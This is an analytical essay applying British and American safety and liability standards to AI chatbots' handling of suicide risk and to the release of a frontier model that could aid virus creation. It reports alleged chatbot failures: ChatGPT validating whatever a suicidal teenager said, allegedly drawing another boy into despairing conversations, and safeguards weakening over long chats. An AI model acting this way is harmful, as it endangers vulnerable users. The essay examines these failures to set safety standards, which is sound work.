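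OpenAI also built a set of long conversations, again chosen because failures were likely, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. However, the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another about what counted as a failure only 71–77% of the time.

Outside researchers have compared several chatbots using simpler tests. For *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky each question would be to answer. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest risk category, but they did not reliably distinguish between intermediate risk levels. Gemini was much less likely than the others to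 answer directly.

The study used single questions, so it could not detect safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. It also recorded whether a chatbot answered, not whether the answer helped, although refusing to give a student national suicide statistics does not make a chatbot safer. In 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had testers pose as teenagers in longer conversations with four leading chatbots, and reported that the replies got worse as the conversations went on. Its tests were closer to real use but relied more on the testers' judgement. All these models are now old, so the results are more useful for deciding how to test a chatbot than for choosing one today.

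### Judged by industry practice

Referring people to a crisis line is the closest thing the main chatbots have to a standard practice. A developer that left it out would find it very hard to defend itself.

Developers differ much more on age. OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT from 13, while Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults. In November 2025, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped allowing under-18s to hold open-ended conversations. An age rule does little if nobody checks users' ages, and developers also differ in how they check.

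It is hard to identify an industry custom for handling long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could break down in long conversations, and said the company was working on safeguards that also carry over from one chat to the next. By October 2025, OpenAI had added reminders to take breaks and was sending sensitive conversations to safer models. These measures show what one company could do, but they don't establish an industry custom.

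If a court used the average developer as its standard, crisis referral might be enough to meet it. The best developer is harder to identify, because one company may have the strictest age rule and another the best monitoring. A court would probably consider each precaution separately, as Judge Hand did with radios. Anthropic's age rule would then be evidence that a company can run a general chatbot for adults only, though OpenAI could reply that excluding teenagers also deprives them of benefits.

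Custom can also miss a danger that the leading company does not yet measure. Until October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm but not other mental health emergencies, such as psychosis. When OpenAI tested the August version of GPT-5 on difficult conversations about those other emergencies, the model's responses complied with the company's desired behavior only 27% of the time. A rival that had copied OpenAI's standard tests that summer would have missed the problem.

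Crisis referral can become a formality. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In its defence to his parents' lawsuit, OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). This is evidence that OpenAI followed the custom of crisis referral. But it also suggests that ChatGPT repeatedly detected possible danger, and a jury could ask why its response did not escalate.

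### Judged by reasonable practicability

The logic of Britain's test of reasonable practicability is easy to apply to chatbots, though Parliament did not write the test for them. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, preventing a death is worth £2 million, and a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at ten times the benefit. The developer must then take any precaution that costs up to £20 million per death prevented. The costs below are invented.

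| Precaution | Cost per year | Deaths it must prevent per year to be required | Main drawback for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date crisis numbers for every country | £1 million | 0.05 | Almost none |
| Sending distressed users to a slower, more careful model | £55 million | About 3 | Slower replies |
| Checking every user's age | £100 million | 5 | Less privacy, some adults locked out |
| Having trained staff review flagged conversations | £780 million | 39 | Much less privacy |

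The cost estimate for the more careful model is based on an assumed 3 billion messages a day. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages, which would be 1.5 million a day. If the detector flags ten times that many and each reply costs an extra penny, the model adds about £55 million a year. An age check costs 50p per user and lasts five years. Staff review 3 million conversations a week, for ten minutes each, at £30 an hour.

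Large developers would find this test demanding. A better safeguard costs about as much to write for a billion users as for a million, but with a billion users it can prevent a thousand times as many deaths. Only precautions whose cost rises with the number of users, such as human review, are likely to be disproportionate. The developer would have to pay for human review if it prevented 100 deaths a year, but not if it prevented ten.

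Nobody knows how many deaths any of these precautions would prevent. OpenAI found that replies improved but did not measure the effect on deaths. Age checks might help less than the publicity suggests, since only two of the eight early lawsuits described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) involved minors, though those cases are not a representative sample of users. Under the British rule, this uncertainty would count against the developer, who would have to prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable.

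It is also unclear how to treat lost usefulness. HSE does not let a firm count costs that fall on other people, so a developer could not add up its users' annoyance. But it could argue that a precaution is less effective than it looks. For example, ending a conversation as soon as someone mentions suicide would cost almost nothing and take only days to introduce, but it might leave a person alone at the worst moment. If it prevented 20 deaths and caused 15, the net benefit would be five lives. Passing the conversation to a safer model would probably be better, even if it cost more.

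Holding back a new model for three months to test it on long conversations protects users if it is more dangerous than the model they already have. If the new model is safer, as the October version of GPT-5 was in OpenAI's tests, the delay leaves users with the less safe one for longer. The developer therefore needs to compare the two models before it can call a delay cautious.

### Judged by a fixed limit

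HSE regards a 1 in a million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable. At that level, a plant with 20 neighbours would kill one of them every 50,000 years on average. A chatbot with a billion users would cause 1,000 deaths a year:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000

The chatbot would meet the limit on risk to each person, but hardly anyone would accept the total harm. Limits on individual risk were not meant to control the total when so many people use one product.

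An average also doesn't show how unevenly the risk is spread. Suppose 10 million of the billion users are at risk of suicide at some point in the year, and all 1,000 deaths occur among them. Their risk is 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's upper limit for the public, so the chatbot is barely tolerable for them even though it is broadly acceptable for the average user. A per-person limit is still useful if a regulator applies it to the group most at risk.

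A limit on total deaths would address the problem of scale, but it would be hard to enforce. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If users resemble the rest of the world, about 90,000 of a billion users would die by suicide each year without any chatbot. An extra 1,000 deaths would raise that number by about 1%, too little to notice in national statistics. Chatbots may also prevent some deaths, and the people saved do not appear in any count.

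A limit on each company's total can also discourage people from using the safer product. Suppose the limit is ten deaths a year. A careful developer with a billion users and a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million per user is exactly at the limit, and so is a careless one with 10 million users and a risk of 1 in a million per user. If all the careless developer's users moved to the careful one, total deaths would fall from 20 to 10.1, but the careful developer would exceed the limit.

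A limit on the rate of failures avoids this problem and is easier to check. For instance, a regulator could prohibit a chatbot from encouraging suicide or giving instructions for it in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations with people who show explicit signs of risk. The definition of failure should cover only clear cases like these, because clinicians disagree about many others. If 1.5 million people a week each had one conversation in which they showed such signs, the limit would still allow 150 clear failures a week, so a regulator might well want a stricter one.

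To be 95% confident that the rate is below even this limit of 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 representative conversations without a failure. A perfect score on 1,000 conversations would show only that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000. A perfect score on conversations as difficult as OpenAI's would be more reassuring, but the company designed its test so that models would not get one. The developer would also have to include long conversations in proportion to their real use, or test them separately.

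### What the lawsuits have decided

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She claimed that the app was defectively designed and that its characters posed as real people. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the developer replied that strict product liability covers tangible goods, not software.

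Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her as treating the app as a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check clearly counts as a defect under that distinction. A single cruel sentence from a chatbot is harder to classify because it is an expression that the design produced.

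Judge Conway ruled only that the case could continue, and law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might give claimants false hope. No jury considered whether the app was defective. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

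Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists strict liability and negligence claims for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and unfair competition claims. Courthouse News reports that the parents allege ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever Adam expressed. This wording helps them with the distinction Judge Conway drew, because it attributes the harmful replies to a design choice. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and points to suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

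If California's courts treat ChatGPT as a product, as Judge Conway treated Character.AI's app, OpenAI may have to prove that its design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the manufacturer bears that burden once a claimant shows that the design caused an injury. A rival's adults-only rule or better monitoring would help the parents most under this test, because juries can consider whether a safer design was feasible. OpenAI could in turn cite rivals with the same weaknesses, but only as evidence.

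The parents may not need to point to a rival, because OpenAI's own improvements could help show that a safer ChatGPT had been feasible. In September 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) described OpenAI's plans to send conversations showing signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, strengthen protections for teenagers and let users add trusted contacts, and to have as many of these changes as possible ready that year. California normally bars claimants from using later repairs to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that juries in strict liability cases may hear about them.

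In February 2026, a judge's order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including Raine. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen by July, and that lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. The litigation could last years. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

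Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. Their main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims, including to parents, that ChatGPT was safe. This accusation compares OpenAI with its own promises, so showing that rivals' chatbots were equally dangerous would not answer it.

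### A careful and competent chatbot

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without self-driving vehicles. Neither comparison depends on how safe competitors' vehicles are.

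A manufacturer cannot meet this standard by pointing to a rival's crashes, or by comparing its cars with the average driver, since that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The requirement about the roads as a whole covers total harm, which the French rail principle GAMAB allows to rise with traffic.

Someone must first decide which human to compare a chatbot with. A psychiatrist would set too demanding a standard for a product that mostly helps with homework and emails, and an average stranger on the internet would set one that is far too lenient. A reasonable choice is a careful adult with basic training in talking to people at risk, such as a crisis line volunteer. That person would notice common warning signs, never explain how to commit suicide, keep trying to connect the caller with someone who could help, and remember what the caller had said the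 day before.

Researchers could compare chatbots with trained volunteers by giving both the same conversations, including ones that last for hours, and asking clinicians to rate the replies without knowing who wrote them. The clinicians would still disagree about some cases, but this would affect both sets of ratings equally. OpenAI's published tests compared its models with earlier models and with its own rules, so they cannot show whether ChatGPT was better or worse than a trained volunteer.

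The test should also include people who don't seem at risk. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, had no history of mental health problems, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering, and that he then died by suicide. If the complaint is accurate, a system that waited for explicit signs of suicidal intent might have reacted too late or not at all. A careful adult who knew his age would probably have worried about where the conversation was going.

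Developers can object that the alternative to a chatbot is often nobody, especially at three in the morning. A chatbot that is worse than a trained volunteer could still save lives if most of its users would never have called one. This argument alone would not satisfy the British Act, which requires both careful driving and safer roads. It would make sense to hold chatbots to the human standard on clear failures, such as encouraging suicide, which a trained volunteer would almost never do. For subtler skills, a regulator could accept a chatbot that falls short of a volunteer if trials showed that people at risk did better with it than without it.

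## The three standards applied to a frontier model

Suppose a developer has finished a model that could help people with little training make a dangerous virus. The developer can release the model now with its ordinary safeguards, or in three months with stronger ones. It has to rely on forecasts because there is no record of similar epidemics.

The numbers below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% with private model weights, stronger safeguards and a law requiring DNA sellers to screen orders. These measures together lower the yearly chance by 0.85 percentage points. (Subtracting the 0.4% from the 1.5% that experts gave for AI that matches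 top virologists would give 1.1 points, or 1,100 expected deaths a year, but would mix two scenarios.)

### What a three-month delay is worth

An extra 0.85% chance of 100,000 deaths is 850 expected deaths a year. If the developer would add the stronger safeguards in three months anyway, waiting avoids a quarter of these, or about 213. UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, puts the value of preventing a death at about £2.5 million in 2025 prices and recommends a disproportion factor of 10. The benefit of waiting, and the most that the delay may cost, are then:

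100,000 × 0.0085 × ¼ × £2.5 million = about £530 million

£530 million × 10 = about £5.3 billion

Suppose the delay would cost the developer £1 billion in lost profit, which is nearly twice the benefit. The Hand formula would allow the developer to release the model now, but the test of gross disproportion would require it to wait.

This calculation favours delay, because it assumes that one developer's delay would have the same effect as better safeguards at every developer and a DNA-screening law, which no company can pass. If the delay achieved only a tenth of that effect, the ceiling would be £530 million and the developer could release now. The developer would have to wait only if the delay achieved more than about 19% of the effect. That might well be the case if its model would be the first to give this kind of help, but probably not if it would be the fifth.

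Other simplifications understate the delay's value. The forecast is for more than 100,000 deaths, and a pandemic could kill millions. HSE also counts avoiding emergency measures, such as evacuations and food bans, as a benefit of safety. The nearest equivalent in an epidemic is a lockdown. If lockdowns cost £500 billion, the harm from one epidemic would rise from £250 billion to £750 billion, and the ceiling would triple.

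The calculation also assumes that the developer can add safeguards later. A developer that publishes the model's weights can't do that, so waiting would avoid the extra risk for as long as people used the model.

### How wrong the forecast can be

The table shows what happens if the forecast is too high or too low by a factor of 10 or 100 while the delay still costs £1 billion.

| Added chance of an epidemic per year | Expected deaths in three months | Most the delay may cost | Decision |
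|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0085 points | 2 | £53 million | Release now |
| 0.085 points | 21 | £530 million | Release now |
| 0.85 points | 213 | £5.3 billion | Wait |
| 8.5 points | 2,125 | £53 billion | Wait |
| 85 points | 21,250 | £530 billion | Wait |

The decision changes at 0.16 points, about a fifth of the forecast. The last row is not credible, since it would mean an epidemic in most years. But the forecast could easily be too high by a factor of 100. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

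Their survey accompanied a laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025, in some cases without their biosecurity safeguards. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete them. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

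Those models are out of date, so the result offers little reassurance to a developer whose model is much more capable. Parry and colleagues also asked what forecasters would conclude if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. That added risk of 0.4 percentage points gives a ceiling of £2.5 billion, so the developer would still have to wait.

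An eight-week trial would fit into a three-month delay. If it showed that the new model helped novices no more than the internet did, the case for waiting longer would be much weaker. But the result might be ambiguous, as it was in a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported.

British and Irish safety practice has a rule for cases this uncertain. According to UKOPA, Ireland's energy regulator does not accept uncertainty about a precaution's benefit as a sufficient reason to leave the precaution out. Here, the rule favours waiting. But an AI developer could call the benefit of almost any precaution uncertain, so the rule can't replace a judgement about cost.

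### Judged by a fixed limit

An added risk of 0.85 percentage points is about 1 in 120 a year. HSE's upper limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year, so the forecast is more than 40 times the limit, even though the epidemic would kill at least 2,000 times as many people. The comparison is rough because the forecast covers every AI model and the limit applies to only one site.

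Suppose instead that this developer accounts for a tenth of the risk that AI adds. With ordinary safeguards across the industry, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the 0.3% baseline, so the developer's share is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is above HSE's limit. With the stronger measures, AI adds 0.1 points and the developer's share falls to 1 in 10,000, which is within the limit. Under HSE's standard, the developer would therefore have to wait three months before releasing the model.

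A stricter limit would not allow it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a frontier model, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its example, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Even with the stronger safeguards, the developer would exceed that limit a thousandfold. The paper offers the number only as an illustration, but using it is no more arbitrary than applying a limit for chemical plants to AI.

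The cost of delay does not affect either result. In practice, a firm would check the limit first and do the cost-benefit calculation only if the model passed.

### Judged by competitors' safeguards

Under industry practice, the developer can release today if rivals already sell equally capable models with ordinary safeguards, but has to wait if most of them have adopted the stronger safeguards. This holds whether the delay would save two lives or 2,000. If a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, matching that rival could mean accepting that a determined user can remove almost all the safeguards.

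Rivals' models also affect the test of reasonable practicability, because some attackers would switch to them during the delay. If three-quarters of attackers switched and were just as successful, the ceiling would fall from £5.3 billion to £1.3 billion, which is still more than the delay costs. The developer could release now only if more than four in five attackers would switch.

### Lost customers and lost benefits

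HSE's rules give little weight to postponed sales, but sales lost permanently to a rival are harder to classify. Suppose these account for £800 million of the £1 billion cost of delay. If a court refused to count them, the cost would fall to £200 million, and the developer would have to wait even if the added risk were only 0.04 points. If the court counted every competitive loss, the developer might claim that a three-month delay would lose it a place at the frontier worth £20 billion. That is well above the £5.3 billion ceiling, so the developer could release now.

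A court should be wary of that larger claim, because it would let a company take less care the more valuable its lead was, even though the same people would be at risk. HSE ignores a firm's financial position for a similar reason. Much of the loss also depends on rivals not waiting. If a regulator made every company wait equally long, few customers would switch, and the precaution would cost much less. The competitive cost is therefore a good argument for a common rule, but a weaker one for releasing the model.

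A delay would also deprive the public of benefits such as faster medical research. A developer can't count this loss because it falls on other people. Ministers deciding whether to impose a delay could count it, because the UK government's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) bases public decisions on all the benefits, costs and risks that affect the wellbeing of UK residents.

The developer can still raise the point another way. The Irish guidance that UKOPA cites also requires weighing the risk a precaution removes against any risk it creates. If three months without the model would lead to the deaths of 250 patients, waiting would cause more deaths than the 213 it would avoid.

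The figure of 250 is hard to prove. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of experts who thought that benefits should count but that nobody can yet measure them well enough to compare with risks. An AI model may help to cure cancer, for instance, but it is very hard to predict how much one particular model will help. The paper recommends concentrating on harm until the measurements improve. This puts a very useful model at a disadvantage, but letting its developer choose the figure for its benefits would be worse. In this case, the developer could avoid much of the problem by giving vetted hospitals and laboratories access before everyone else.

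### Is not building the model a practicable precaution?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reminds AI developers that safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they try to reduce it. The surest way to eliminate the danger from a model is not to build it. British law does not automatically require this. UKOPA explains that without some limit on the duty to reduce risk, economic activity would cease. But a developer can treat cancelling the model as one more precaution and compare the cost of cancelling with the benefit.

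Suppose the model would earn £4 billion a year. With the stronger measures in place, AI still adds 0.1 points to the yearly risk, or 100 expected deaths. Preventing them is worth £250 million, and the ceiling is ten times that, £2.5 billion. Cancelling the model would cost more than the ceiling, so the developer may go ahead. If only the ordinary safeguards will ever exist, AI adds 0.95 points, or 950 expected deaths, and the ceiling rises to about £24 billion. Cancelling would then cost less than the ceiling, so the developer must cancel the model.

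In these figures, one developer again gets credit for the whole industry's effect. If it got credit for a tenth of that effect, the ceiling in the second case would be £2.4 billion and the developer could build the model even without good safeguards. The test of reasonable practicability can therefore permit a very dangerous model if it is profitable enough. Caputo and colleagues, by contrast, say a developer should not deploy a system whose safeguards cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

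A developer can also try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data. Feakins and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove all of it from so much text, but removing some could still lower the risk. This is much cheaper to do before training than afterwards, when the developer would have to retrain the model from scratch. A developer that first considers its precautions on the day of release may find that the best ones have become very expensive, and it should not be able to use that expense as an excuse when it could have avoided it.

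### Does the test break down when the harm is extinction?

Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear infinite. They think the ALARP principle eases this problem, because a developer can stop reducing the risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

That works only if the improvement has a finite value. If extinction is infinitely bad, any precaution that makes it even slightly less likely has an infinite benefit, so no sacrifice would be disproportionate and the developer could never stop adding precautions.

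Counting only people alive today gives a finite but almost unusable number. Eight billion deaths at £2.5 million each come to £20,000 trillion. A precaution that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth £20 million, and the developer might have to spend up to £200 million on it. No test could detect such a small difference, so nobody could say which precautions the developer had to take. The £2.5 million is also a poor guide to the value of preventing extinction, because it derives from a figure the British government used for new road schemes, which was based on what people would pay for a small reduction in risk.

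The test is still useful for choosing among precautions. If £10 million of monitoring lowers the risk twice as much as £10 million of filters, the developer should buy the monitoring first, whatever value it places on human survival. It should also take any cheap precaution that clearly helps. But the developer can't use the test to decide when the remaining risk is low enough, which requires a limit.

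### An extinction estimate as a yearly risk

Some people in the industry think the risk of extinction is far above any such limit. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk at above 10% within a decade. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year.

Extinction would kill everyone, so this is also each person's yearly risk of death. HSE's upper limit for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. Hubinger's estimate is about 100 times that, and ten times the limit for workers in dangerous jobs. To stay within the public limit, the risk over the decade could be no more than about 0.1%. If Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be ten times the public limit.

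His estimate covers the whole industry, while HSE applies its limit to particular activities. If five developers shared an allowance of 1 in 10,000, each would get 1 in 50,000, so assessing them separately would make the limit stricter for each. The estimate is also one person's judgement and cannot be checked against experience.

Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. This is consistent with his estimate of about 10% over the decade, because the risk could be almost zero for five years and then about 2% a year for the next five. His estimate is therefore not a reason to withdraw today's models. But if he is right, a regulator that enforced HSE's limit would allow current models and have to stop some later ones.

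### Judging an irreversible harm in advance

A lawsuit would come too late after an epidemic and would be impossible after human extinction. But the test of reasonable practicability can be applied before an accident. British regulations require the operator of a major pipeline to prepare a safety document before it finishes the design, according to UKOPA. The document must show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and evaluated the risks. Caputo and colleagues propose a similar process for AI, in which a developer would forecast a model's capabilities before training, plan safeguards to match, and repeat the assessment during and after training. The developer would assess the model again after release if new kinds of attack appeared or people found ways to make the model more capable.

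Such documents can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a company writes up a decision it has already made. Buhl and colleagues propose that an independent reviewer examine the safety case and assume that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In the epidemic example, the developer would have to show that the added risk was below 0.16 points, which it probably couldn't do with forecasts that differ by a factor of 200.

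Putting the burden on the developer makes sense here because releasing too early could do much more harm than waiting unnecessarily. An unnecessary delay would lose the developer £1 billion, but it could still release the model in three months. Releasing too early may contribute to an epidemic, and the developer can't take the weights back if it has published them. But the same reasoning could justify another three-month delay after the first, and another after that. A regulator that orders a delay should therefore say at the start what evidence would end it, such as a laboratory trial in which novices with the safeguarded model do no better than novices with only the internet.
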